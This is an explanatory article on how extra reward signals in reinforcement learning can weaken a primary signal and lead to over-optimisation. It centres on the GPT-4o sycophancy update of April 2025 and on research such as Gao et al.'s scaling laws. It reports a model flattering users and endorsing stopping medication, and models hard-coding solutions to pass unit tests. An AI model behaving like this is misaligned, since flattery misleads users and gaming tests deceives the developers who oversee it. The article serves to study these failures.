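# How additional reward signals can weaken a primary one in reinforcement learning, and the over-optimisation that follows

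## Reward signals, proxies and over-optimisation

Reinforcement learning is a stage in the training of a language model. The model produces responses, a person or another program scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score is a reward signal. Developers commonly use several at once, such as one for correct answers, one for safety and one for how much users liked the reply, and one signal can change the effect of another. If a primary signal has been restraining a bad behaviour, adding another signal can weaken that restraint even though the primary signal is still in place. Training can then push the model towards whatever the additional signal rewards by mistake. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives this explanation for an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that left the chatbot flattering its users.

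Judging that explanation takes some knowledge of how training turns scores into behaviour.

### The training loop

Reinforcement learning begins after the developer has pretrained the model to continue text, mostly from the web, and fine-tuned it on examples of good answers. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that fine-tuning gives the model a specific answer to copy, while reinforcement learning only marks some responses as better than others.

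In each turn of the training loop, the program draws a prompt from a stored set, such as a request for comments on a business plan. The model generates several responses, which differ because it picks each word at random from a probability distribution. Each response then receives a score, usually one number for the whole text. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that responses similar to the high-scoring ones become more likely and responses similar to the low-scoring ones become less likely.

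Algorithms differ in how they determine whether a reward is high. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DVAO* (2026) takes as its starting point for training on several rewards, compares each response's score with the average for its group. If four responses to the business-plan prompt score 2, 4, 4 and 6, the average is 4. The update makes the last response more likely and the first less likely, and leaves the middle two alone.

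The update carries no information about why a response scored well. If the best-scoring comments on the plan were both more accurate and more complimentary than the rest, the update makes both accuracy and compliments more likely.

### Where the scores come from

The best-known source is a reward model, which learns from human comparisons. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, and training fits those numbers so that they predict the annotators' picks. The standard formula, due to Bradley and Terry, is

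P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. Equal scores predict an even split. A gap of 1 predicts that annotators will choose A about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Only the gap counts, so adding ten points to every score changes no prediction. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe others copied, used 33,000 prompts for this step, by Lambert's account.

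A reward model's score is a proxy for what the developer wants and only partly agrees with it. The model compresses many people's context-dependent judgements into one number. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that superficial features survive this compression well, such as an authoritative tone or formatting that annotators tended to approve of. The annotators are also a proxy for later users, and Lambert notes that paid raters in a controlled setting may not want what those users want. Some developers replace the annotators with an AI judge, which makes it easier to collect many comparisons, but the score then inherits that judge's blind spots.

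In mathematics and programming, a rule-based checker can score the output by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the program against a set of tests. This is safer in one respect, because a confident tone doesn't raise the score. But the checker scores only the final answer or the test results, so a lucky guess gets the same score as a sound derivation that ends in the same number. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also cites language models that hard-coded solutions to pass unit tests when the task called for a general program.

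User reactions are the third source. OpenAI says thumbs-up and thumbs-down data is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But each rating reflects one person's reaction at one moment. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's first statement on the April update, blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". The company's later post added that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses.

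These scores can cause trouble even when they are good. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a score that correlates with the true reward under the starting model's behaviour. Training moves the model away from that behaviour, towards responses where the correlation may no longer hold.

### Several signals, one objective

The algorithm needs a single number per response, so developers usually add the signals up:

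r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂

Here r₁ is the primary signal's score, r₂ is the additional signal's score, and the weights w₁ and w₂ are numbers that the developer chooses. Training does not simply maximise r, however. The model entered this stage with a great deal of useful ability, and a model that chases reward without limit can end up producing repeated text or nonsense. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for change:

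expected r − (1/β) × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's distribution of responses has moved from the starting model's. To compute it, we sample responses from the trained model, divide each response's probability under the trained model by its probability under the starting model, and average the logarithm of that ratio. The result is zero when the two models behave identically and large when the trained model often gives responses that the starting model almost never gave.

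β sets the exchange rate between reward and change. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, call it optimisation pressure: a larger β makes the penalty cheaper and moves the model further towards high-scoring responses. The objective has an exact solution, which multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(βr) and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Practical algorithms only approximate it, but it is the easiest way to see what β does.

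Take a prompt to which the starting model gives a flattering answer 20% of the time and a candid one 80% of the time, and suppose the combined reward scores flattery one point higher. The odds of flattery start at 1 to 4. With β = 1 training multiplies them by about 2.7, and the model flatters in 40% of its answers. With β = 3 the multiplier is about 20 and the share rises to 83%. The KL divergence goes from 0.11 to 0.93 between the two cases. The reward is the same in both, and so is the one-point gap; the extra flattery comes entirely from pressing harder. (A response that the starting model never gives stays at zero under this formula, whatever its score.)

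Lambert and Wang et al. both put β directly in front of the KL term, so a larger β in their formulas keeps the model closer to its start. Their β is the reciprocal of the one used above. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) replaces the weighted KL penalty with a hard limit, maximising the proxy's score subject to a KL divergence of no more than K. Raising K has much the same effect as raising β in the convention above.

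Best-of-N sampling also optimises against a reward, but without training the model. It draws N responses to a prompt and keeps the one that scores highest. Like β, N controls how strongly the reward is optimised, with a larger N tending to select higher-scoring responses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the resulting KL divergence as log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 0.6 for four draws and 5.9 for a thousand. Each further step away from the starting model therefore takes many more draws than the last. Researchers who study proxies often use best-of-N alongside reinforcement learning because it isolates the effect of selecting on a score from the other effects of training.

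### Three ways to lose what was wanted

Over-optimisation is optimising a proxy so far that true quality falls while the proxy's score keeps rising. For example, a call centre manager who wants callers' problems solved might pay staff a bonus for each call they close. At first, staff learn the price list and stop putting people on hold, so they close more calls and solve more problems. Then she doubles the bonus and staff start to hurry. The number of closed calls keeps rising, but the number of solved problems peaks and begins to fall.

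Some of the staff also discover that hanging up on a difficult caller counts as a closed call. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a feature that the score rewards by mistake. Over-optimisation and reward hacking often occur together, and Wang and colleagues treat the terms as closely related. The difference is that over-optimisation refers to how far the score has been pushed, while reward hacking refers to the flaw that was exploited to raise it.

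Now suppose the manager gives every caller ten minutes instead of five. More problems get solved per call, but the queue gets longer. Nothing is wrong with the measurements. The manager wants both good answers and short queues, and she has to trade one against the other. A better count of solved problems would stop the hanging-up, but it would not shorten the queue. Similarly, when a model gets worse in some respect after a developer adds a signal, the signal may be rewarding something by mistake, or it may be rewarding something users value that conflicts with another goal.

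Newcomers also tend to confuse over-optimisation with over-fitting. In over-fitting, as Lambert explains, a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model gets better at earning the score on both new and old prompts, but the score does not accurately measure the intended goal.

Formal definitions differ slightly on when over-optimisation or reward hacking begins. Aouad and colleagues define over-optimisation as the regime in which a higher proxy reward means a lower true reward. *Correlated Proxies* uses "reward hacking" only for a model that ends up with less true reward than the starting model had. Under that stricter definition, a model could be well past its peak true reward and still not count, provided it remains better than it was before training. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov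 (2022) call a proxy "unhackable" if raising its expected score can never lower the true one. They prove that, if the model can behave in any randomised way, this holds only in trivial cases, such as a score that is the same for everything. The theorem shows that a harmful way of raising the score exists, but not that training will find it.

### Sycophancy

The GPT-4o case involved sycophancy, which means agreeing with, praising or validating a user when accuracy or sound judgement calls for something else. For example, a user might write, "I feel fine now, so I've stopped taking my blood-pressure tablets. Good decision, right?" A sycophantic reply would be, "Absolutely, you know your body best." A sound reply would point out that the tablets may be why the user feels fine, and suggest talking to a doctor about the decision.

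A model's wrong answer is sycophantic when the user's stated belief causes it. Agreement alone is not the problem, since users are often right. Shapira and colleagues also exclude what they call competency failures, the errors a model makes even when the user has signalled no view. For example, a model that would tell any user the tablets were optional, whatever that user believed, lacks medical knowledge.

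### Weight and influence

A weight is the number a developer multiplies a signal by before adding the signals together. Influence is how much the signal changes which responses training favours. One can change while the other stays fixed, though people easily confuse them.

A reward signal can steer training only through differences in the scores it gives to responses to the same prompt. A safety signal that gives every response to a prompt the same score therefore has no influence on that prompt, however large its weight. A signal's influence can also be overridden while its weight stays the same. If the primary signal has a weight of 1 and scores a candid response 0.5 points above a flattering one, training on that signal alone favours the candid response. If a second signal, also with a weight of 1, scores the flattering response 0.7 points higher, training on both favours the flattering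 response by 0.2 points, although the primary signal's weight is still 1. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o concerns influence in this sense. The company believes that its changes, taken together, weakened the primary signal's influence, and it does not claim that anyone reduced the signal's weight.

A signal can lose influence at constant weight in at least four ways. Another signal may pull in the opposite direction, as in the example just given. More goals may have to share the limited change that the KL term allows, which Lambert calls a "KL budget". Another signal's scores may vary more from one response to the next, which in standard GRPO gives that signal more influence than its weight suggests, as *MO-GRPO* (2025) and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) both warn. Or another signal may be easier to raise, so that training improves that one and makes little progress on the harder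 one.

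## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to it over the following year, mostly to change its personality and make it more helpful. Each update includes many small changes to the training process. Staff often test these individually, then combine them in a single model and evaluate that model for launch. OpenAI suspects that combining the changes caused the problems with the April 2025 update.

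### From rollout to rollback

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI expected users to notice little change and made no formal announcement, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality".

Users noticed many sycophantic replies. In *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, Gerken reported for BBC News that one user told the chatbot they had decided to stop taking medication, and it replied, "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey." Bloomberg described a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT replied with aphorisms praising hunger, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI. Another user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot answered that it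 "has potential", according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

People shared these exchanges because they were striking, and at least two of the three users were baiting the model. OpenAI declined to comment on the medication case. The examples show what the model could be led to write, but not how often it wrote such things to people who weren't testing it, and OpenAI's two posts give no figure for that. The company conceded that, beyond flattery, the model was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

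On Sunday 27 April, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying" (the date is from Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*). Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions placed before every conversation. On Monday it began returning ChatGPT to an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the old version first and that paying users would follow on Tuesday. After the rollback, a CNN (2025) reporter asked the chatbot whether she was a god, and it answered that no evidence supported the idea in any literal sense, though one question is a weak test of the rollback.

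### OpenAI's diagnosis

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI's statement of 29 April, offered little explanation beyond the remark about short-term feedback. The company's post of 2 May gave much more detail. According to that post, the update combined candidate improvements to the handling of "user feedback, memory, and fresher data, among others". Each "had looked beneficial individually", but each may have contributed to the model's sycophancy once they were combined. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

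OpenAI's central claim is that the changes, taken together, "weakened the influence" of its primary reward signal, and that this signal had until then kept the model's sycophancy under control. It says users' preference for agreeable responses "likely" amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

OpenAI states as fact that it added the thumbs signal, but it says only that it "believes" the primary signal lost influence. It introduces its account, published one week after the rollout finished, as an "early assessment".

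The claim also covers fresher data and memory. These don't score responses, so it is less obvious how they could weaken the primary signal, and OpenAI does not explain. One possibility, though only a guess, is that the new data changed the mix of prompts the model trained on. If many of the new prompts were casual chats, and the primary signal gave every response to a casual chat about the same score, then that signal would have had less influence over the finished model even if its weight stayed the same.

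Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can favour flattery. A user who shares a business plan may press thumbs-down out of disappointment if the response lists its flaws, and thumbs-up if the response calls it brilliant. Reinforcement learning needs scores for responses that no user has seen, so OpenAI presumably trained a reward model to predict the ratings. Such a model would correctly predict higher ratings for responses that praise the user.

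It is unclear how new it was for OpenAI to use these ratings as a reward. Simon Willison, a software developer who commented on the second post, was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be doing so for the first time, since it had been collecting the ratings for a couple of years. But OpenAI had described thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback in its first post as a regular part of how it teaches its models. It may have previously used the ratings for something else, such as choosing examples for fine-tuning, and made them a reward only in April. If it had also rewarded earlier versions for thumbs-up, the April update would have changed only how much the ratings counted, and the explanation that a new signal upset the existing balance of rewards would be weaker.

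### Why the review missed it

OpenAI's pre-launch checks include offline evaluations, which test each candidate model on fixed sets of prompts, without live users. These evaluations cover mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the April model generally did well on them. But no evaluation in the deployment process tracked sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work had not yet reached the people who approved launches.

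Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic, a rival developer, had built an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, points to public datasets for testing it. OpenAI ran safety evaluations that could block a launch, but these mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, rather than harm to users such as someone asking for reassurance about giving up medication.

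Human testers came closer to catching the problem. Experienced staff talk to each new model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off. Others were more concerned about its tone and style. But users seemed to like the model in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gives a new model to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those to the existing one. OpenAI launched the model because of these reactions, and later called this "the wrong call".

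The company's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and usage patterns. Thumbs ratings had also supplied the additional reward signal, so the company used much the same kind of signal to train the model and then to approve it. Suppose training on the ratings teaches a model both to explain things more clearly and to tell people that their plans are brilliant, and both habits earn more thumbs-up. When the A/B test then shows a rise in thumbs-up, nobody can tell from that number how much came from clarity and how much from flattery.

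The A/B test could still catch some problems. If OpenAI used a reward model to predict ratings, wrong predictions could have taught GPT-4o an odd turn of phrase that scored well in training but irritated users. An A/B test would catch that, but not a response that users like and that is bad for them, because it measures what users like. To catch such responses, OpenAI needed a check that did not depend on users' approval, such as an offline test in which a user states a false belief and the evaluator records whether the model goes along with it.

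According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many versions of the April update and narrowed them to a handful by their scores on intelligence and safety evaluations. The company then compared these in A/B tests and picked the one that users preferred. This further selection resembles best-of-N sampling, with whole models in place of single responses. With so few candidates, the extra optimisation would be mild, but it pushed in the same direction as the thumbs signal had during training. If one candidate happened to flatter users more than the others did, and they preferred it for that, this procedure would tend to choose it.

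### How far the evidence supports the diagnosis

OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but it had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy at the time, so its separate tests of each change may well have missed an increase in sycophancy. Its statement therefore leaves two explanations open. Several changes that were harmless alone may have been harmful together, or the thumbs signal alone may have made the model markedly more sycophantic.

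An experiment could show whether the thumbs signal alone or the combination of changes caused the sycophancy. OpenAI could train one copy of the model with every change except the thumbs signal and another with only the thumbs signal, then score both for sycophancy. If only the second were sycophantic, the thumbs signal would be the cause. If neither were very sycophantic, the combination would be. OpenAI reports no such retraining in its two posts. The rollback is good evidence that something in the update was responsible, but it doesn't show which part, because it removed every change at once.

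OpenAI does not identify the primary signal. It could have been a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons, a score for compliance with the Model Spec, or something else. The difference matters because a signal that directly penalises flattery would discourage it on every prompt where the model might flatter, whereas one that rewards accuracy would discourage it only where flattering the user means getting a fact wrong, and would do little about excessive praise for a poem. OpenAI gives no weights either. It may have left the primary signal's weight unchanged or reduced it to make room for the added signal, and both would fit the phrase "weakened the influence".

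While the incident was still going on, Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, offered a rival explanation. Announcing the first fix, he said that the company had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had found an antidote. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, published the old and new system prompts, which a user had extracted from the chatbot. The old prompt told the model to adapt to the user over the course of the conversation, and Willison described it at the time as the cause of the sycophancy.

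OpenAI says that it changed the prompt to mitigate much of the harm quickly, and it began a full rollback the next day, which suggests that the prompt was not the whole cause. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive whom The Decoder quoted at the time, argued that fine-tuning a model to be sycophantic embeds the behaviour in its parameters, where prompting alone can't undo it. Both the prompt and the training may have contributed, since an instruction to adapt to the user could easily bring out a tendency that training had strengthened. The prompt may have contributed a good deal to some of the most widely shared examples, but OpenAI's second post leaves the launch prompt out of its account of what went wrong in training.

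There is little evidence that ChatGPT's memory feature was to blame. The feature lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations, which could plausibly make sycophancy worse by giving the model information about what that user believes and hopes to hear. OpenAI has seen memory exacerbate the effects in some cases but has no evidence that it broadly increases them. Willison was very suspicious of the feature, which was new at the time, and after reading the second post he thought it might be involved, though not definitively the cause.

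The decision to launch exposed the 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week to a model that was already sycophantic. The company's own testers had voiced unease before the launch.

### Later reporting from inside OpenAI

Hill and Valentino-DeVries investigated the episode for *The New York Times* in November 2025. The newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. Their account broadly matches OpenAI's but differs on several points relevant to diagnosing what went wrong.

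OpenAI internally called the chosen version of the update HH. Four employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it each day. By then, OpenAI considered how many people came back daily or weekly an important measure, so the "usage patterns" in its description of its A/B tests mattered to the company.

OpenAI wrote in May that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The accounts could just possibly both be true, if the discussion took place on Slack and never entered the formal test results. Even so, if the employees are right, the warning was much more specific than a feeling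 that something was slightly off, which makes the decision to launch look worse.

The reporting also gives a simpler cause. On Monday 28 April, the teams that work on ChatGPT met to find out what had gone wrong. They examined what went into HH and concluded that in training they had "weighted too heavily" the exchanges that users liked. This explanation does not involve memory or fresher data. Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, had already suggested a similar cause when she told a Reddit forum that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" in using feedback. Georgetown Law also writes of "heavier weights on user satisfaction metrics", although the OpenAI passages it quotes in support mention an additional signal but no weights.

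A heavy weight on the thumbs signal would reduce the primary signal's influence, so the reporters' version is consistent with OpenAI's mechanism. It differs on the cause, and therefore the remedy. OpenAI could correct a single overweighted signal by reducing its weight, but if several changes together caused the problem, it would have to test combinations for side effects that no single change had shown. The reporters' phrase paraphrases what employees told them and may be imprecise. The finding also seems to come from the same early inquiry as OpenAI's post of 2 May, so the two accounts may report the same conclusion at different lengths.

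OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was itself among the updates Altman had in mind when he complained of sycophancy, which is awkward for the official account. OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. In its May post, the company had described the restored model as giving "more balanced responses", which may be true by comparison with HH.

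If GG was already too sycophantic, the primary signal had only partly held sycophancy in check. The April changes could then explain why the behaviour got worse, but its original cause must be earlier. One possible cause appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, which relays reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI had shown ChatGPT users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their preferences. The article doesn't tie this to any particular update, but it suggests that users' preferences entered training in more than one way, perhaps well before thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were used as a reward. If the primary signal had also been trained on such comparisons, it too may have favoured agreement to some degree.

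The April update, HH, was live for less than a week, which limits how much harm anyone can attribute to it. *The Times* found nearly 50 cases, over a period of months, of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. *California man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT fuelled delusions*, in The Straits Times, describes Michael Lines's lawsuit against OpenAI over a manic episode. Lines talked to GPT-4o for weeks in 2025, so his conversations can't all have been with HH, and his allegations remain untested.

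### What OpenAI promised

In May 2025 OpenAI committed to treating personality, reliability, deception and hallucination problems as possible grounds for blocking a launch, and to acting on testers' impressions "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Under that rule, the testers' unease about HH could have blocked its release. The company also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process, let volunteers try some models before release, and publish the known limitations of even minor updates.

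Most of the measures OpenAI described are meant to catch a sycophantic model after training. OpenAI said less about changing the training itself. In its first post, it mentioned refining "core training techniques" and changing how it uses feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It did not commit in either post to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward.

Whether long-term satisfaction would be a better target depends on how OpenAI measures it. Return visits are the obvious measure, but HH had done well on those too. People may come back every day because the chatbot solves their problems or because it flatters them. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period would help only if users eventually tired of the flattery or left because bad advice had hurt them enough, and some of the users who stayed longest with GPT-4o were among its most devoted admirers.

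Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a group on trustworthy AI at Stanford, told Fortune (2025) that fully addressing sycophancy would take substantial changes to how developers build and train models. OpenAI later added a separate reward signal to reduce sycophancy when training GPT-5. But in July 2025 Georgetown Law could find no technical details of the fixes to GPT-4o and no arrangement for outsiders to verify them. Its open questions included how the April update had scored on OpenAI's internal metrics, what score a model needed for launch, and what testing showed that the fixes had worked.

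OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. Four months later, Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reported that a coalition of 42 state attorneys general had subpoenaed the company for records on several subjects, including model sycophancy. If those records cover the training runs, they could show what the primary signal was, how heavily OpenAI weighted the thumbs data, and whether anyone ever retrained the model without that data.

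## What happens when one reward model is optimised too far

In explaining the GPT-4o update, OpenAI assumes that training will push a model towards whatever behaviour a flawed signal rewards once nothing counteracts that signal. Well before the update, researchers had measured what happens when a model is trained hard on the score from one reward model alone.

### Summaries that improved and then got worse

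In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained a reward model on human comparisons of summaries, then used reinforcement learning to make the language models' summaries score higher on it. To find out how far they could trust the reward model, they trained several summarisers against an early version of it, each with a different KL penalty. Human labellers compared the resulting summaries with ones written by the original posters.

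Light optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries. As optimisation got stronger, labellers liked the summaries less, although the reward model predicted they would like them more. Eventually, the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference.

Even the team's later reward models were biased towards longer summaries. When labellers improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while other people preferred it 76.4% of the time. ROUGE, an older automatic score that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, was an even worse target. When the team optimised ROUGE with best-of-N, quality peaked sooner than with any of the reward models, and at a much lower level.

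These results come from human judgements, but they cover one task and only a few levels of optimisation. Human judgements are expensive, and collecting the training comparisons alone took labellers thousands of hours.

### Replacing the judges with a larger model

Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by replacing human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They called it the "gold" model and defined true quality as its score. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels.

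Next they optimised a language model against a proxy, by best-of-N or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. The optimisation did not use the gold score, just as a developer's training run cannot use what people would really think of each response.

The proxy reward model is deliberately smaller than the gold model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture fully, and a small proxy falls short of a large gold model in a similar way.

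### The two curves

Gao and colleagues found that a simple formula described the gold score for each method:

best-of-N: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting model, measured in standard deviations of the gold score, and d is the square root of the KL divergence. The researchers fitted a and b separately for each method, and the values depend on the proxy. Roughly, a sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and b sets how soon it starts to fall.

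The best-of-N formula is easy to work through. Written out, it is ad − bd², whose slope is a − 2bd. The slope reaches zero at d = a/(2b), where the gold score peaks at a²/(4b). (A caption in the paper calls a/(2b) the maximum score, but it is where the maximum lies.)

With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2. The table also gives a proxy score, set equal to d for simplicity. In the experiments, the proxy score rose in a nearly straight line.

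| Draws per prompt | KL divergence | d | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 147 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 16 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

When the number of draws rises from 147 to 22,000, a quarter of the gain disappears and quality falls back to its level at six draws. At 24 million draws the whole gain is gone, but a developer who could see only the proxy column would have no reason to stop.

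The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data from up to 1,000 draws, then tested it with 60,000. It predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the original data.

Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the peak gold score and to go past it. Best-of-N only picks among responses that the starting model already gives, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model at every step and the changes accumulate. KL divergence is therefore a poor measure for comparing the two methods. Their gold scores look much more alike when plotted against the proxy's score, though reinforcement learning reaches a higher peak. The formula for reinforcement learning's gold score has a known defect near d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

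### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Optimising an imprecise proxy doesn't necessarily lower the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus random noise, and that the gold score and the noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. Choosing the response with the highest proxy score then selects partly for quality and partly for luck, so the gold score keeps rising, but half as fast as the proxy score.

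Gao and colleagues explain a fall by pointing to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy would learn to give them higher scores. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in that data, and the proxy keeps rewarding extra length even though it no longer helps. They interpret noise as mostly affecting *a* and the failure on unfamiliar responses as mostly affecting *b*.

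### Model size, data and the KL penalty

Larger proxies gave better gold scores. In reinforcement learning, the researchers could use the same value of a for every proxy size and let only b shrink as the proxy grew. A small change in b has a large effect because the curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). To use invented values again, if a = 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of about 7 to about 20 and raises the best gold score from 1.36 to 1.79.

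More comparisons helped too, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same ones made no difference.

The size of the language model being optimised mattered less than the researchers expected. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. Only two sizes were compared, so this is weak evidence that larger models are no better at exploiting a proxy.

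Developers rely on the KL penalty to keep training in check, but at a given KL divergence, models trained with the penalty had no better gold scores than models trained without it. The penalty made training settle earlier on the same curve, much as stopping the run early would. It also raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence, widening the gap between the proxy and gold scores. The penalty can therefore limit over-optimisation, but developers have to set it at about the right strength without knowing where the gold score peaks. Gao and colleagues warn that their finding on the penalty may be particularly sensitive to training settings.

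### Later tests of the pattern

Direct alignment algorithms have no separate reward model to exploit, because they train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) still found that Gao's reinforcement-learning curve fitted their results well, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the gold score. A quadratic in d, the shape of Gao's best-of-N curve, fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall in performance is better established than the exact formula. Wang and colleagues also conclude that over-optimisation persists across reinforcement learning, direct methods and selection among finished responses.

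Gao and colleagues had found no tidy rule for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues derived one in 2026 by treating optimisation as a search for the best of many candidates whose quality follows a bell curve. The best of m such candidates beats the average by at most about σ√(2 log m), where σ is the spread in quality. A set of M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, so it can't help anyone find more than the best of those. A KL limit of K imposes a separate ceiling of σ√(2K). The achievable gain is therefore at most

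σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of responses relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), further optimisation has no more information to draw on and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

Tests of the rule used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, with the number of comparisons, M, increasing from 600 to 300,000. The peak gold score grew in line with √(log M), which rises by only 40% over that 500-fold increase in data. The pattern held when noise reversed a third of the labels, though the fit was looser. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted about as well. The experiments used best-of-N and reweighted stored responses rather than training a language model against the proxies.

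Developers can also collect new comparisons as the model changes and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a run into k rounds should add b·d·log k to the final gold score if a and b stay the same, so each extra round should add less than the last. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with small models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Over-optimisation shrank as the reward models improved, but most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth with every design. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked much better than the alternatives.

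### Rubrics as rewards

More recently, developers have begun to score open-ended answers with rubrics. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, such as "identifies the correct diagnosis". Another language model, the verifier, marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Explicit criteria ought to be harder to game than a single learned score.

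Models still over-optimise rubric rewards. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 write rubrics and used them to train an 8-billion-parameter model on medical and financial questions. With the initial rubrics, the model's quality peaked early and then dropped quickly, both in comparisons judged by GPT-4.1 and on professional benchmarks.

The researchers trace the problem to errors in how the reward model scores the best responses. A response's probability after training grows exponentially with its reward, so under strong optimisation the highest-scoring responses count for far more than the rest. In their calculations, a reward that ranks the top tenth of responses correctly comes close to the best possible result at moderate KL divergence, even if it misgrades all the others. If the reward misgrades the top responses, performance improves at first and then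 collapses as optimisation continues.

The initial rubrics were less accurate on stronger answers, matching GPT-4.1's preferences on 66% of pairs from a weaker model but only 40% of pairs from a stronger one, counting ties as errors. In one medical case, two good answers both scored 18 out of 20 until a revised rubric added criteria that only one of them met, including a call for urgent imaging. Repeatedly revising the rubrics this way, using varied and excellent answers, delayed the decline until late in training but did not prevent it. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons, which may make the method look better than it is, though the benchmark scores also improved.

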